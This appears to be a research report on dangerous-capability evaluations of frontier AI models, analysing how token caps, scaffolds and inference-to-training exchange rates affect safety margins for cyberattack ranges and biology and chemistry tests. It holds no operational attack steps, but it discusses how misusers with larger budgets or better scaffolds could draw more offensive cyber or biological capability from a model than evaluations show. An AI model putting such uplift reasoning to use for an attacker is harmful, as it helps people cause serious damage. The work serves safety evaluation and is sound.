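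The Last Ones has 32 steps, from exploring the network to stealing data from a protected database, and no model has finished it on fewer than 30 million tokens. An early version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview was the first to complete all the steps, in April 2026. According to AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities*, it finished in three of ten attempts with 100 million tokens each, completed 22 steps on average, and was still improving at the token limit. The network had no active defenders, and setting off alarms carried no penalty. A 100-million-token run cost about $85 with Claude Opus 4.6 and $1.19 with DeepSeek's V4-Pro, as The Decoder's *open weight models now match frontier cyber performance* reports from AISI's tests.

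Large budgets may help attackers more than defenders. *Beyond Success Rate* (2026) finds that success on Cybench, a set of offensive tasks, rises with spending. On BOTS v1, a defensive benchmark, higher spending did not reliably improve scores, and Claude Opus 4.8 scored highest with roughly a tenth of the tokens that DeepSeek's models used.

### Longer tasks need more tokens

AISI also looked at which tasks need the large budgets. For 78 capture-the-flag tasks and 211 of METR's software engineering tasks, it took the fewest tokens with which any model had succeeded and compared them with the time a skilled person would need. Tokens *T* rose with human time *h* as a power law:

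$$T \propto h^{e}, \quad e \approx 0.7 \text{ to } 1.0$$

On this reading, a task that takes a person ten times as long needs 5 to 10 times as many tokens, so a fixed budget cuts off the longest tasks first. This reading also explains why average scores rise so smoothly, since each increase in the budget brings slightly longer tasks within reach. The curve's shape also depends on the benchmark. If a benchmark has no long tasks, its curve will flatten early even for a model that could use a much larger budget.

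AISI's examples do not fit this exponent. It says that a one-minute task takes thousands of tokens, an hour-long task millions and a week-long task billions. Between a minute and an hour, human time grows 60-fold and tokens about 1,000-fold, which implies an exponent of about 1.7. When AISI raised the budget on its cyber tasks from 2.5 million to 50 million tokens, the length of task that one recent model could complete 80% of the time grew from about 40 minutes to about 4 hours. That is 20 times the tokens for tasks six times as long, which also implies an exponent of about 1.7.

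Perhaps AISI fitted the relationship in the other direction, with human time rising as a power of tokens. The two examples would then give exponents of about 0.6, not far from the published range, and a task ten times as long would need 10 to 27 times the tokens. If a 20-hour attack needs 30 million tokens, a test of a 200-hour attack would need 150 to 300 million on the first reading, where tokens rise as a power of human time, and 300 to 800 million on the second.

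The tasks also vary widely around the trend, and AISI has tested it only for cyber and software engineering. *OSWorld 2.0* (2026), a benchmark of everyday computer work, finds that agents take more steps on tasks that take people longer. But 44% of the tasks that people found easy were hard for the agents, often because the tasks involved reading or interacting with a screen. For such work, human time would be a poor basis for setting a token budget.

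### Three causes of a plateau

A model may stop improving because it can't solve the remaining tasks, because its scaffold uses the extra tokens poorly, or because the evaluator's protocol ends the run. Only the first reason justifies a smaller safety margin, since someone misusing the model can build a better scaffold and doesn't have to end the run where the evaluator did.

A token cap is the easiest cause to identify, because the evaluator can remove it. In an example from May 2026 in AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?*, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 worked on six cyber tasks that would each take an expert more than eight hours. With a cap of 2.5 million tokens, it solved five of them on every attempt but not the sixth. Without the cap, it solved the sixth on every attempt too.

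AISI keeps the 2.5-million-token cap to compare models over time, and because the newest models would otherwise solve so many tasks that it could no longer estimate how long a task they can handle. In July 2026, AISI used the same cap to compare open models with closed ones. The cap is sensible for tracking progress, but an evaluator who bases a safety margin on those results has to measure the budget shortfall from 2.5 million tokens, even though AISI has tested some of the same models with 50 million.

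A later range, Zero Energy, shows how quickly a generous cap can become too small. AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) describes a better-defended network with no deliberately built way in. Constantin's *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours* (2026) reports that GPT-6.2 Astra solved it in all 12 runs, at a median cost of $168, and GPT-6 Astra in all 11 completed runs, at a median of $429. It also mentions a misconfiguration in the test. If AISI had stopped each run at $85, the price of a full run on The Last Ones with Opus 4.6, it would have missed at least half of each model's successes.

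*Beyond Success Rate* estimates the effect of smaller budgets by replaying finished runs and cutting them off earlier. The results can hide a limit set on the original runs. On Cybench, DeepSeek's V4-Pro seemed to gain almost nothing from larger budgets, but its original run had a low limit, so there was little high-budget work to replay. The paper warns against concluding that the model can't benefit from a larger budget.

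An evaluator can check whether a token cap limited performance by looking at why runs ended. On TerminalBench, 34% of McFadyen and colleagues' runs without feedback used up their tokens, which is consistent with the rising curves. On the other four benchmarks in the main experiment, at most 8% did, and the rest ended because the model kept giving the same answer. Raising the cap alone would change little on those four, but a scaffold that got the model to try something new might still help.

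Dividing 5 million tokens among ten fresh attempts, instead of using them all in one run, raised success on Humanity's Last Exam from 42% to 61%. Most of the models had plateaued within a single run, so the scaffold partly caused the plateau. A model is probably less likely to abandon its earlier answers when it can see them.

The rise on HealthBench is even larger, from 50% to 78%, where success means scoring above the median. Part of this rise may come from grading errors, because the best of ten attempts is more likely to be one that the automatic grader overrated. The grader's scores, on a scale from 0 to 1, typically differed by about 0.24 from those of two stronger graders. McFadyen and colleagues argue that these errors cancel out because they go in both directions, but that applies to an average, not to the best of ten attempts. The result for Humanity's Last Exam is more reliable,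 because the grader there accepted only one of 2,186 wrong answers.

A limit in the model itself is the hardest cause of a plateau to establish, because the evaluator first has to rule out the others. On The Last Ones, Claude Sonnet 4.5 levelled off with much of the attack unfinished, and the researchers think it had reached the limit of its ability. A newer version of Mythos Preview also levelled off, but it had completed most of the steps, so the test had little left to measure. GPT-5.6 Sol failed every attempt at Zero Energy, but those failures alone don't show whether it lacked the ability or needed a larger budget or a better scaffold. AISI acknowledged in March that it could not precisely separate the scaffold's contribution from the model's.

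Even when a model's average score has really levelled off, the model can still be improving on some tasks, and someone misusing it may care about only one of those. *EdgeBench* (2026) let agents work on 134 tasks for 12 hours at a time. Their average scores followed a smooth S-curve in the logarithm of time, much like the curves for search in Hex, but progress on individual tasks varied widely.

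## How the rate changes from one model generation to the next

Until late 2025, evaluators had little reason to raise the token budget of a cyber test. According to AISI's March 2026 study, earlier models lost track of their progress or failed to recover from mistakes, so longer runs mostly added cost. Since November 2025, leading models have made productive use of budgets 10 to 50 times larger than evaluators typically allow. An evaluator who used the older models' saturation point to set a safety margin would have added almost none. For the newer models, the additional 1 to 1.7 OOM of useful inference is equivalent to 5 to 15 times the training compute at Ord's rate of 0.7. Figures from last year's models can therefore become outdated within months, either because the slope of the curve has changed or because the same slope now holds over a longer range.

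### The widening gap between small and large budgets

AISI's clearest evidence of a change comes from the 80% time horizon, the length of task, in hours of expert work, at which a model succeeds 80% of the time. The recent model's horizon, described above, became six times longer when its budget rose from 2.5 million to 50 million tokens. Using the trend line through the leading models, AISI estimates that the same increase now raises the horizon from about 2 hours to 14. For models released over the past year, this trend is about 60% steeper at the larger budget.

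These figures give a rough idea of how quickly extra tokens have gained value. Suppose that the horizon at 2.5 million tokens doubles every 4.7 months, as AISI estimated in February 2026. It then grows 5.9-fold in a year. With a trend 60% steeper, the horizon at 50 million tokens grows 17-fold. The gap between the two budgets, now a factor of 7, would have been much smaller a year earlier:

$$7 \div \frac{17}{5.9} \approx 2.4$$

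Per tenfold increase in tokens, the horizon would have doubled then and would grow about 4.5-fold now.

The estimates for the largest budget are uncertain. In May, the longest task in AISI's suite took an expert 12 hours, and only six tasks took eight hours or more. Unless AISI has since added longer tasks, the 14-hour figure is an extrapolation. AISI's later estimates for large budgets, where the newest models solve nearly every task, rely on a statistical fit that penalises extreme values.

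*EdgeBench* supports the same conclusion without using human completion times. On 18 of its tasks, the improvement that agents made in two hours of work rose about eightfold between GPT-5-Codex in September 2025 and GPT-5.5 in April 2026. A larger share of the newer agents' submissions beat their previous best, so more frequent submissions don't explain the rise. But the benchmark fixes time rather than tokens, so some of the rise may come from newer models processing more tokens per hour.

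### Reach, reliability and efficiency

McFadyen and colleagues split the progress between generations into reach, reliability and efficiency. Reach is the share of tasks that a model solves in at least two independent runs, so a single lucky success doesn't count. Reliability is how often the model solves the tasks within its reach, and efficiency is how few output tokens it needs to solve them.

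The table shows the estimated change from the oldest to the newest model, 10 to 12 months apart, on tasks of average difficulty. The last column gives the rank correlation (Kendall's τ) between a model's release date and the slope of its success curve. A value of 1 means that each model had a steeper curve than every older one, and 0 means no relation.

| Benchmark | Reach (points) | Reliability (points) | Output tokens per solved task | Slope and release date (τ) |
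|---|---|---|---|---|
| Capture-the-flag tasks | +49 | +22 | 4 times fewer | 0.94 |
| FrontierMath | +63 | +61 | no clear change | 0.60 |
| TerminalBench | +25 | +15 | 1.5 times fewer | 0.60 |
| SWE-Bench Pro | +4 | +10 | 1.2 times fewer | 0.20 |
| Humanity's Last Exam | +19 | +22 | no clear change | 0.07 |
| HealthBench | +10 | no clear change | 2 times fewer | −0.07 |

Gains in efficiency, reliability and reach each change the curve differently. If a new model were only more efficient, its curve would keep the same shape but shift left, and an old exchange rate could still hold. METR (2026) notes that a single efficiency figure could then describe progress, but sees some reason to believe that new models gain most at high spending. Greater reliability raises the whole curve, which makes its rising part steeper. Greater reach adds tasks that the model solves only late in a run, so the curve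 keeps rising at budgets where an older model's was flat. Since most of the progress came from reach and reliability, an evaluator can't update an old curve just by rescaling the tokens.

The averages also hide some reversals. AISI reports that newer models do worse than their predecessors on roughly 10 to 30% of tasks, depending on the suite. Jorgensen, Mitchell and colleagues find in *Decomposing Smooth Agentic Inference Scaling* that it is hard to predict which previously unsolved tasks a new model will solve.

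The way a misuser spends the tokens also matters. McFadyen and colleagues found that, on all five benchmarks in their main experiment, newer models gained less from splitting a budget among ten fresh attempts instead of using it in one long run. GPT-5.2, Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4 even did worse on FrontierMath with ten attempts than with one. An evaluator who measures the rate by splitting the budget might therefore miss much of what newer models gain from long runs.

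### Why exam scores show no steady trend

Ruiloba Portilla looked for a similar change in the Artificial Analysis data and didn't find one. The analysis grouped models by the half-year of their release and fitted a line to score against the logarithm of tokens, up to the peak score. On AIME, the slope fell steadily. On GPQA Diamond, Humanity's Last Exam and a test of reasoning over long documents, it rose and fell with no clear trend. The token budget at which scores peaked mostly grew, with the long-document test as the main exception.

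The two studies' results conflict less than they seem to. Humanity's Last Exam is the only benchmark they share, and McFadyen and colleagues also found almost no relation between slope and release date on it. They found steeper curves on cyber tasks, FrontierMath and TerminalBench, where a model can run code and check its work. Ruiloba Portilla's four benchmarks consist of questions rather than long tasks of this kind. The evidence for FrontierMath and TerminalBench is also fairly weak, since six models in random order would give a τ of 0.6 or more about 7% of the time. The capture-the-flag result, with ten models, is much harder to attribute to chance.

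Saturated benchmarks explain part of the remaining difference. As scores on AIME approach 100%, extra tokens can add fewer and fewer points. A standard model from educational testing, the Rasch model, shows the effect. It assumes that the probability *p* of solving a task depends only on the gap between the model's ability θ and the task's difficulty *d*:

$$\ln\frac{p}{1-p} = \theta - d$$

Suppose that using ten times as many tokens always adds one unit of ability. A model that solves a task 5% of the time would then rise to 12.5%, one at 50% to 73%, and one at 90% to 96%. Over successive generations, the curve would first steepen and then flatten. The points gained from more training would change in the same way, so both terms in *r* = *b*/*a* would rise and fall together and the exchange rate would stay the same. A steeper curve therefore does not by itself show that the rate has risen.

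*CurveShift* (Meng, Wang and colleagues, 2026) used this model to examine whether AI progress has shifted towards harder tasks. In METR's time-horizon data, a single rising ability reproduced most of the apparent shift. A smaller effect remained on LiveCodeBench, a set of programming-contest problems that models answer without a scaffold. Models released since September 2024 solved about 25% of the hard problems, compared with about 18% predicted from their results on easier ones. Some of the growth in reach on hard tasks may likewise reflect only that older models could already solve the easy ones. This objection applies less to AISI's time horizons, whose only ceiling is the length of the available tasks.

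The two studies also measure different slopes. Each AISI curve shows one model as its budget grows, while Ruiloba Portilla's lines connect different models, some of which generated more text than others. The slopes of those lines therefore partly reflect differences between the models. The budget at the peak score is also noisy because it depends on a single run in each period. Ruiloba Portilla describes the GPQA Diamond exchange rate as a snapshot because the data were too sparse to show whether it was changing.

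Both studies suggest that the useful range of budgets has grown, which can look like a change in slope. In *When Agents Slow Down*, Liu, Mang and colleagues (2026) gave four agents up to 100 million tokens on each of 14 open-ended problems and rated their solutions on the Elo scale. They compared the agents with independent sampling, which gains 400 Elo for every tenfold increase in compute, as in Jones's toy model. Several agents gained faster than this at first, but in the pooled results all of them were gaining more slowly by the largest budgets. The budget at which they slowed varied between agents and tasks. If a new generation moved only this turning point, from 5 to 20 million tokens, a test around 10 million would show a steeper curve even though the slopes on either side had not changed. Evaluators should therefore record the slope and the useful range separately.

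### Larger tasks or more effort per task

A newer model may also use more tokens because it takes on larger tasks. The AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt distinguishes this from spending more on the same task by comparing the model's cost with that of human labour (Greenblatt (2026), in *Distinguish between inference scaling and "larger tasks use more compute"*). Suppose an expert costs $125 an hour and a model completes one-hour tasks for $5, or 4% of the human cost. If its successor completes ten-hour tasks for $50, the share is still 4%, and Greenblatt would not call the increase inference scaling. If the successor instead needs $50 for a one-hour task, the share rises to 40%, which leaves little room for another such increase before the expert becomes cheaper.

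Greenblatt expects a model's cost to grow in proportion to task length at first, as a person's does. Beyond some length, cost grows faster, so doubling the task length might take eight times the compute. More capable models stay in the proportional range for longer tasks. Greenblatt illustrated this with invented data, and Ord replied that in METR's real data, some models' horizons grew much faster than their cost at small budgets, and the curves of several OpenAI models crossed. Greenblatt answered that METR's curves show how models perform when an evaluator cuts runs off early, which probably understates what a model could do if someone set it up for a small budget.

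By this measure, AISI's estimates for the leading models mostly reflect larger tasks. With 20 times the tokens, the models complete tasks 7 times as long, so the token budget per hour of human work only about triples. Greenblatt's caveat applies here too, because AISI also estimated the smaller-budget results by cutting off longer runs.

The distinction matters for a compute margin because training can't replace tokens that the task requires. A large program takes a certain number of tokens to write, however capable the model is. If an attack needs at least 30 million tokens and the evaluator allows 2.5 million, a model with 100 times more training compute may still fail the test. The evaluator could then wrongly conclude that the capability is a long way off. On this arm of the L-shaped curve, more training no longer helps, and the evaluator has to raise the token budget instead. The exchange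 rate applies only to tokens beyond the minimum, such as those a model uses to search, check its work and try again.

### How often to measure the rate again

Suppose that an evaluator measured a rate of 0.6 on an earlier generation, but the rate for the current one is 0.9. No study has measured such a drift, but it would stay within the range of published estimates. For a 100-fold (2 OOM) budget shortfall, the margins are:

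- at the old rate, 0.6 × 2 = 1.2 OOM, a factor of 16
- at the new rate, 0.9 × 2 = 1.8 OOM, a factor of 63

Using the old rate makes the margin too small by a factor of four. Anthropic used to require new tests after effective compute rose by that same factor. The error grows with the shortfall and would reach a factor of 16 when the shortfall is 10,000-fold.

Theory suggests that such a drift might eventually stop. *Learning Shrinks the Hard Tail* (Levi, 2026) analyses a simple mathematical model in which the failure rate after *k* attempts falls as *k*⁻ᵝ. The exponent β rises with the amount of training data until it reaches a limit set by the share of very hard problems. Ten times more attempts halve the failures at an exponent of 0.3 and reduce them to a quarter at 0.6. Levi found the same pattern in simulations and in two small experiments with real data. These were far simpler than an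 agent's work on a computer network, so they don't indicate when a real exchange rate would settle.

How often an evaluator needs to remeasure the rate depends on how much error they can accept in the margin. If the margin may be wrong by a factor of two (0.3 OOM), the rate can drift by 0.15 for a 2 OOM shortfall and by 0.1 for a 3 OOM shortfall. If the rate rose steadily from 0.6 to 0.9 over a year, the evaluator would have to measure it every six months for the 2 OOM shortfall and every four months for the 3 OOM shortfall. The successive models that McFadyen and colleagues tested from each developer came out three to six months apart, so one measurement per generation would be about right.

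A new version of an existing model can also justify a new measurement. The later version of Mythos Preview completed The Last Ones, a simulated attack, in six of ten attempts, up from three, and finished a second simulated attack that no model had finished before.

A smaller test can help an evaluator decide when to repeat the full measurement. Jorgensen and colleagues could distinguish successive generations using 20 runs capped at one million tokens, while the full evaluation took five runs on each of 107 tasks, with a budget of 50 million tokens per run. The smaller test can show that the models have changed enough to make the old exchange rate doubtful, but it doesn't provide a new one.

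Ideally, the rate should come from the same family as the model under test, because families can differ in how long they keep improving with more tokens. On Humanity's Last Exam with feedback, Opus 4 and Opus 4.6 were still improving at the token cap, while all three OpenAI models had levelled off. To measure the rate, an evaluator needs at least two models that differ in training compute but share training methods, such as the original versions of DeepSeek's V4-Flash and V4-Pro. For closed models, usually only the developer can provide a suitable pair and disclose the training compute. An outside evaluator could use a rate from the newest open family, but should still measure the useful range on the model under test. Measuring that range requires no information about the model's training.

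## Whether a rate from games and mathematics carries over to hazardous tasks

Most measured exchange rates come from board games, mathematics, programming contests and exam questions. There appears to be no published rate for a dangerous capability, so an evaluator who wants a margin for cyberattacks or biological weapons has to use a rate from a harmless field.

### What borrowing a rate assumes

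A hazardous task can be much harder than an exam question and still have the same exchange rate, because only the ratio *b*/*a* has to carry over.

The ratio would carry over perfectly if models had a single general ability θ that grows with training compute *T* and inference compute *I*:

$$\theta = \alpha \log_{10} T + \beta \log_{10} I$$

Suppose also that the chance of solving a task depends only on θ and the task's difficulty, as in the Rasch model. Two models that tie on one task then have the same θ and tie on every other task. The exchange rate is therefore β/α on every task, so an evaluator could measure it on mathematics problems and apply it to any other task.

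This fails if a task also needs an ability that training improves and inference doesn't. Suppose that a task depends on reasoning with weight *w* and on stored knowledge with weight 1 − *w*, and that ten times more training raises knowledge by γ. The rate for that task is

$$r = \frac{w\beta}{w\alpha + (1-w)\gamma}$$

With invented values of β = 0.7 and α = γ = 1, the rate is 0.7 for pure reasoning, 0.35 for an even mixture and zero for pure recall. For a 1,000-fold budget shortfall, the corresponding margins would be factors of 126, 11 and 1.

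### Task features that could change the rate

McFadyen and colleagues suggest that the subject of a benchmark matters less than whether a model can use extra compute to search, revise, use tools and check its work. Ord expects inference to help most on tasks with objectively verifiable solutions, and also on tasks that have many steps or take people a long time. These observations suggest four relevant features of a task: how easily the work can be checked, whether there is feedback along the way, whether the task divides into steps, and how much it depends on knowledge.

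Extra attempts are useful only to someone who can recognise the one that worked. If an attempt costs $1 and a program can test it for free, $1,000 buys 1,000 tested attempts, but if each test takes $999 of materials and labour, the same money buys one. More training still helps in that case because it makes the single attempt more likely to succeed.

Making answers easy to check may do more to extend the useful range of inference than to raise the exchange rate. In Epoch AI's 2023 survey, the rate was slightly lower for answers that were easy to check, but inference could substitute for training over 6 OOM of inference instead of 1.45. To benefit from the longer range, a model also has to keep searching after its first acceptable answer. *FrontierCS* (2025) contains 156 open-ended computer science problems scored by a program. Larger reasoning budgets alone did not close the gap between models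 and human experts, and models often settled for code that merely worked.

Feedback during the work lets a model drop a wrong approach before using up its budget. In McFadyen and colleagues' tests, feedback on whether an answer was correct helped most on Humanity's Last Exam, where the models had no tools. It made no significant difference on FrontierMath and TerminalBench, where they could run code and see the result. The speed of feedback also matters, because in 30 days someone can run a one-minute test 43,200 times but a three-day test only ten times, however many tokens they have.

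Dividing a task into steps helps most when the model can check each step. Suppose a task has ten steps and the model gets each one right half the time. If it can check only the final result, it needs 2¹⁰ = 1,024 full attempts on average, or about 10,000 steps. If it can check every step and repeat the failures, it needs about 20 steps.

Without those intermediate checks, a better-trained model has a large advantage. If it gets each step right 80% of the time, it completes the whole task in 10.7% of attempts, 110 times as often as the weaker model. OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026) describes a similar problem in biological experiments, where errors compound and one step with a low success rate can hold back a whole project.

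Extra inference compute helps least on tasks that depend on knowledge. *Test-Time Scaling in Reasoning Models Is Not Effective for Knowledge-Intensive Tasks Yet* (Zhao, Hooi and Ng, 2025) tested 14 reasoning models on factual questions without letting them look anything up. OpenAI's o4-mini generated more than eight times as many reasoning tokens at higher effort, but its accuracy barely changed. Claude Sonnet 4 reasoned for almost three times as long and gained less than 2 points in accuracy.

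Longer reasoning also made some models more likely to guess. As GPT-5 mini's reasoning on one benchmark grew from about 300 to 3,300 tokens, its share of wrong answers rose by more than 15 percentage points. For gpt-oss-20b, 95% of the new errors on that benchmark came from questions it had declined to answer at lower reasoning effort.

Zhao and colleagues explain the limit with information theory. Some facts, such as a little-known person's birthday, can't be worked out from the question. If *A* is the correct answer, *W* the model's weights and *Y* its output, then

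$$I(A;Y) \le I(A;W)$$

where *I* here stands for mutual information, the amount that one quantity reveals about another. However long the model reasons, its output can't reveal more about the answer than its weights contain. For such facts *b* is zero, and so is the exchange rate.

A model can use a web search to find a fact that isn't in its weights, but inference can't replace training when a task needs a fact that isn't anywhere the model can look either. This could happen in biology, where some practical knowledge has never been published. OpenAI's tests include questions whose answers are known only to people who have tried the procedure.

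The table gives a rough comparison of hazardous fields on these features:

| Feature | Cyber tasks | Written biology and chemistry questions | Laboratory work |
|---|---|---|---|
| Checking an answer | Usually cheap | Needs an expert or an answer key | Expensive |
| Feedback | Within seconds or minutes | None, unless the evaluator provides it | Often slow |
| Steps | Many, often easy to check | Fewer, mostly reasoning | Many, costly to check |
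| Knowledge | Often public or found on the target | Partly unpublished | Includes practical skill |

### Cyber tasks

On these features, cyber tasks resemble programming and mathematics more than they resemble laboratory work. *Substantive Frontier Model Evaluation for Beginners*, from the Center for Strategic and International Studies, a think tank in Washington, attributes AI's rapid progress in this field to the fact that cyber operations take place entirely on computers and developers can easily validate the skills involved.

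Easy validation makes both inference and training more effective, so it doesn't necessarily produce a high exchange rate. If a program can confirm that an attack worked, a developer can reward the model for it in reinforcement learning. Both *a* and *b* then rise, and their ratio could move either way. AISI's curves were still rising at 50 million tokens, which shows that the rate is above zero up to that budget but not whether it is closer to 0.3 or 1.

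Success is also harder to confirm in a real attack than in a test task. A company's network doesn't contain a piece of text that confirms success, and a failed attempt may alert the defenders. A rate from tests that allow retries without penalty could therefore be too high for a well-defended target.

Before releasing GPT-5.6 Sol in July 2026, OpenAI tested it with large inference budgets on widely used, well-protected software. Automatic checkers confirmed the model's progress in stages, but it produced no working exploit of critical severity in standard configurations. Two months later, OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) rated the newer model at the Critical level in cybersecurity. The tests and budgets may have differed, but this suggests that a better model achieved what its predecessor had not achieved with extra inference.

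### Biology and chemistry at more than one budget

Few published biology or chemistry results show the effect of extra inference, and most of those compare effort settings or product versions instead of token budgets. The clearest are in *FrontierScience* (Wang, Lin and colleagues, 2026), an OpenAI benchmark in physics, chemistry and biology. Its Olympiad set has 100 short-answer questions. Its Research set has 60 problems, 20 per subject, and each should take a researcher at least three to five hours. Another model grades the research answers out of ten, and an answer needs seven points to count as a success.

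OpenAI has also compared its standard models with their Pro versions. According to the *GPT-5 System Card*, OpenAI treated gpt-5-thinking as High capability in biology and chemistry, the level at which a model could give a novice meaningful help with a known severe threat. OpenAI also ran its biological evaluations on gpt-5-thinking-pro because parallel inference compute can raise some scores. The *GPT-5.6 System Card* includes the same kind of comparison for GPT-5.5 on two design tests. In one, the model must pick which of five similar proteins binds to a target. In the other, it competes with a freely available program at designing DNA sequences.

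| Test | Model | Less inference | More inference |
|---|---|---|---|
| *FrontierScience*, Olympiad | GPT-5.2 | 67.5% | 77.1% |
| *FrontierScience*, Research | GPT-5.2 | 18% | 25% |
| Protein binding | GPT-5.5 and GPT-5.5 Pro | 0.4% | 0.0% |
| DNA design | GPT-5.5 and GPT-5.5 Pro | 13.8% | 16.5% |

The last two rows rest on the assumption that GPT-5.5 Pro, like the GPT-5 version, adds parallel compute to the same model. Even if that is correct, they are weak evidence. The 2.7-point difference on the 550 DNA tasks would be only about 1.2 standard errors, given one independent attempt per task. On protein binding, the older GPT-5.4 scored 3.5%, so the difference between 0.4% and 0.0% is probably noise.

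The *FrontierScience* results are better evidence for transfer. With extra inference, GPT-5.2 gained 0.48 units on the Rasch scale for the Olympiad questions and 0.42 for the research problems. The gains are similar even though the two sets differ greatly in difficulty, as one would expect if the extra inference raised a single general ability.

The effort results cover only the inference half of the exchange rate, and Wang and colleagues don't divide them by subject. The gain on the Research set is about four problems out of 60. It also depends on the model, since o3 scored slightly lower at high effort than at medium.

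OpenAI plots GPT-5.6's results on its four laboratory-knowledge tests against reasoning effort and states the best scores. GPT-5.6 Sol reached 55.5% on virology troubleshooting and 48.0% on TroubleshootingBench, which uses unpublished laboratory procedures. Both scores were already above the levels OpenAI associates with strong experts, so a margin would not change the conclusion. On ProtocolQA, which asks how to correct errors in common published protocols, the model scored 43.5%, below the expert level of 54%.

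Closing that gap would take a gain of 0.42 units on the Rasch scale, the same as GPT-5.2's gain on the research problems. If a similar gain were still available beyond the effort levels that OpenAI tested, a misuser could bring GPT-5.6 Sol to the expert level with extra inference alone. But if the model's errors come from missing knowledge, extra inference might not help. OpenAI already treats the model as High in biology, so its classification would not change in either case.

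Refusals make such curves harder to interpret. On a 60-question test of practical biological knowledge, GPT-6 Astra scored 63.3%, or 90.0% if refusals count as correct answers, a difference of 16 questions. If a model's refusal rate changes when it reasons for longer, the slope partly reflects its safety training. OpenAI attributes some large changes in Astra's reported scores mostly to safety training.

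Chemistry has even less evidence of its own, partly because OpenAI gives priority to biological evaluations, where it sees the more severe threats.

### From written answers to the laboratory

The argument for transfer is strongest for the parts of biology and chemistry that a person could do at a desk. Performance rises smoothly with inference compute on many unrelated benchmarks, and a model that reasons well in one science usually reasons well in others. *FrontierPhysics* (2026), which tested agents on 56 research tasks, adds some indirect support. None of the 26 configurations passed more than 46 of its 168 runs, and a manual review found that the leading agents were limited mainly by a lack of rigour and expert intuition rather than by gaps in knowledge. Extra inference could plausibly improve rigour, since a model can recheck its argument, but intuition may depend more on training.

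Results in medicine seem to point the other way, because HealthBench scores stayed flat even when McFadyen and colleagues raised the budget to 10 million tokens. They suggest that the questions may depend on knowledge, the automatic grader may have reached its limit, or the scaffold may suit the task badly. But resubmitting answers raised success by 14 points, with almost all of the gain in the first three submissions. The results are therefore better evidence for a short range over which extra inference helps than for an exchange rate of zero.

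Laboratory work gives a stronger reason to doubt that the rate carries over. CSIS reports a study in which non-experts with a frontier model had 4.7 times the odds of writing a feasible laboratory protocol as people who had only the internet. For example, a 10% chance would rise to 34%. But in a trial where 153 participants had to carry out the work, AI had no significant effect on whether they completed several stages.

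Neither study varied the inference budget, and a trial of this size could miss a moderate effect. The trial also used models from mid-2025, which are now well behind the best ones. Still, the two results suggest that a large gain on written questions can be considerably smaller in the laboratory. *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* (2026), a review, warns that accuracy on written or simulated tasks may not predict performance in a laboratory. An exchange rate measured on written questions could therefore be correct for those questions and still give far too large a safety margin for physical work.

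Testing can be the bottleneck even when a computer does the design. CSIS describes how researchers used AI to generate thousands of candidate genomes for viruses that infect only bacteria. They tested nearly 300 in the laboratory, and 16 were viable. More inference could have produced more candidates, but it would have helped only if it also improved the choice of which to test.

A low rate doesn't make the margin negligible if the shortfall is large. At a rate of only 0.2, the 100,000-fold shortfall that Ord considers would still equal ten times more training compute, provided extra inference kept helping over the whole range.

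### Measuring a harmless counterpart

An evaluator can reduce the uncertainty by measuring the rate on harmless tasks with the same structure. For cyberattacks, the tasks could use practice networks with defenders and a limit on failed attempts. For biology, they could involve troubleshooting ordinary laboratory protocols, as in ProtocolQA. Refusals distort ProtocolQA results less, since counting them as correct raises Astra's score by only 4 points.

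The measurement would take three steps:

1. Match the harmless tasks to the hazardous ones on checking, feedback, steps and knowledge. If a misuser could afford only ten laboratory tests, the model should receive only ten results.
2. Measure the rate on the harmless tasks with a pair of models like DeepSeek's V4-Flash and V4-Pro, each at several inference budgets.
3. Run one model on the hazardous questions at two budgets and compare its gain on the Rasch scale with its gain on the harmless tasks.

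A similar gain in the last step would make it more plausible that the rate carries over, although it would test only the inference half of the rate. To tell an increase from 18% to 25% apart from chance at two standard errors, an evaluator needs about 270 independent attempts at each budget.

Without such a measurement, the range of exchange rates should include both zero and one. Zero allows for tasks that depend on missing knowledge or slow laboratory tests. One is slightly above most of the token rates measured so far, though a few rough estimates are higher. For a 100-fold shortfall, this range gives a margin between a factor of 1 (no margin) and a factor of 100. If a curve is still rising, as it is for cyber tasks, the rate is above zero up to the tested budget. For laboratory work the whole range remains open, so an evaluator who chooses the upper end for safety may set a margin 100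 times too large.

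## What later scaffolds add: compute-equivalent gains

An evaluator measures an exchange rate with the scaffolds available at the time, but people may use the model for years afterwards with better ones. If the developer has published the weights, users can also fine-tune the model, and nobody can withdraw it. A safety margin therefore has to allow for improvements that nobody has invented yet, which was one purpose of the sixfold buffer in Anthropic's 2023 policy. The best guide to how much future improvements will add is how much earlier ones added.

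### Measuring an improvement in training compute

Davidson, Denain and colleagues (2023), in *AI capabilities can be significantly improved without expensive retraining*, reviewed post-training enhancements, which are techniques that improve a model after its initial training. They converted each one into a compute-equivalent gain, the factor by which training compute would have to grow to bring the same benefit. The calculation has four steps:

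1. Train a model with compute *C* and measure its performance without the enhancement.
2. Measure the performance of the same model with the enhancement.
3. Estimate the training compute *C′* that a model without the enhancement would need to match it.
4. Divide *C′* by *C*.

Davidson and colleagues used only published results, looking for cases where a small model with the enhancement outperformed a larger model without it. The ratio of the larger model's training compute to the smaller model's is a lower bound on the gain.

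One example from Davidson and colleagues is a 2021 experiment with GPT-3 on mathematical word problems. The researchers fine-tuned a copy of the model as a verifier. For each problem, the model wrote 100 solutions and submitted the one the verifier rated highest. With this method, a model with 6 billion weights outperformed an ordinary fine-tuned model with 175 billion. Both had trained on 300 billion tokens, so their training compute was proportional to their size. Davidson and colleagues put the ratio at 26 (the rounded sizes would give 29). Because the smaller model did better, the compute-equivalent gain was more than 26.

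They also estimated how much compute the enhancement required. The verifier was trained on 100 solutions to each of 7,500 problems, at about 200 tokens per solution, for a total of 150 million tokens, or 0.05% of the original training. Running the system took about 200 times as much inference compute as a single answer, because the model generated 100 solutions and the verifier processed them all.

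### What the 2023 survey found

Epoch AI, in a summary with the same title, reports that the gains were typically between 5-fold and 30-fold. The one-time cost was always below 10% of the cost of pre-training and often below 0.1%. The cost of inference usually didn't increase, but in some cases it rose by up to about 100 times, and for the verifier it rose by even more. Davidson and colleagues estimated that GPT-4's training compute cost around $50 million. At 0.1% of that, an enhancement would cost $50,000, which far more people can afford.

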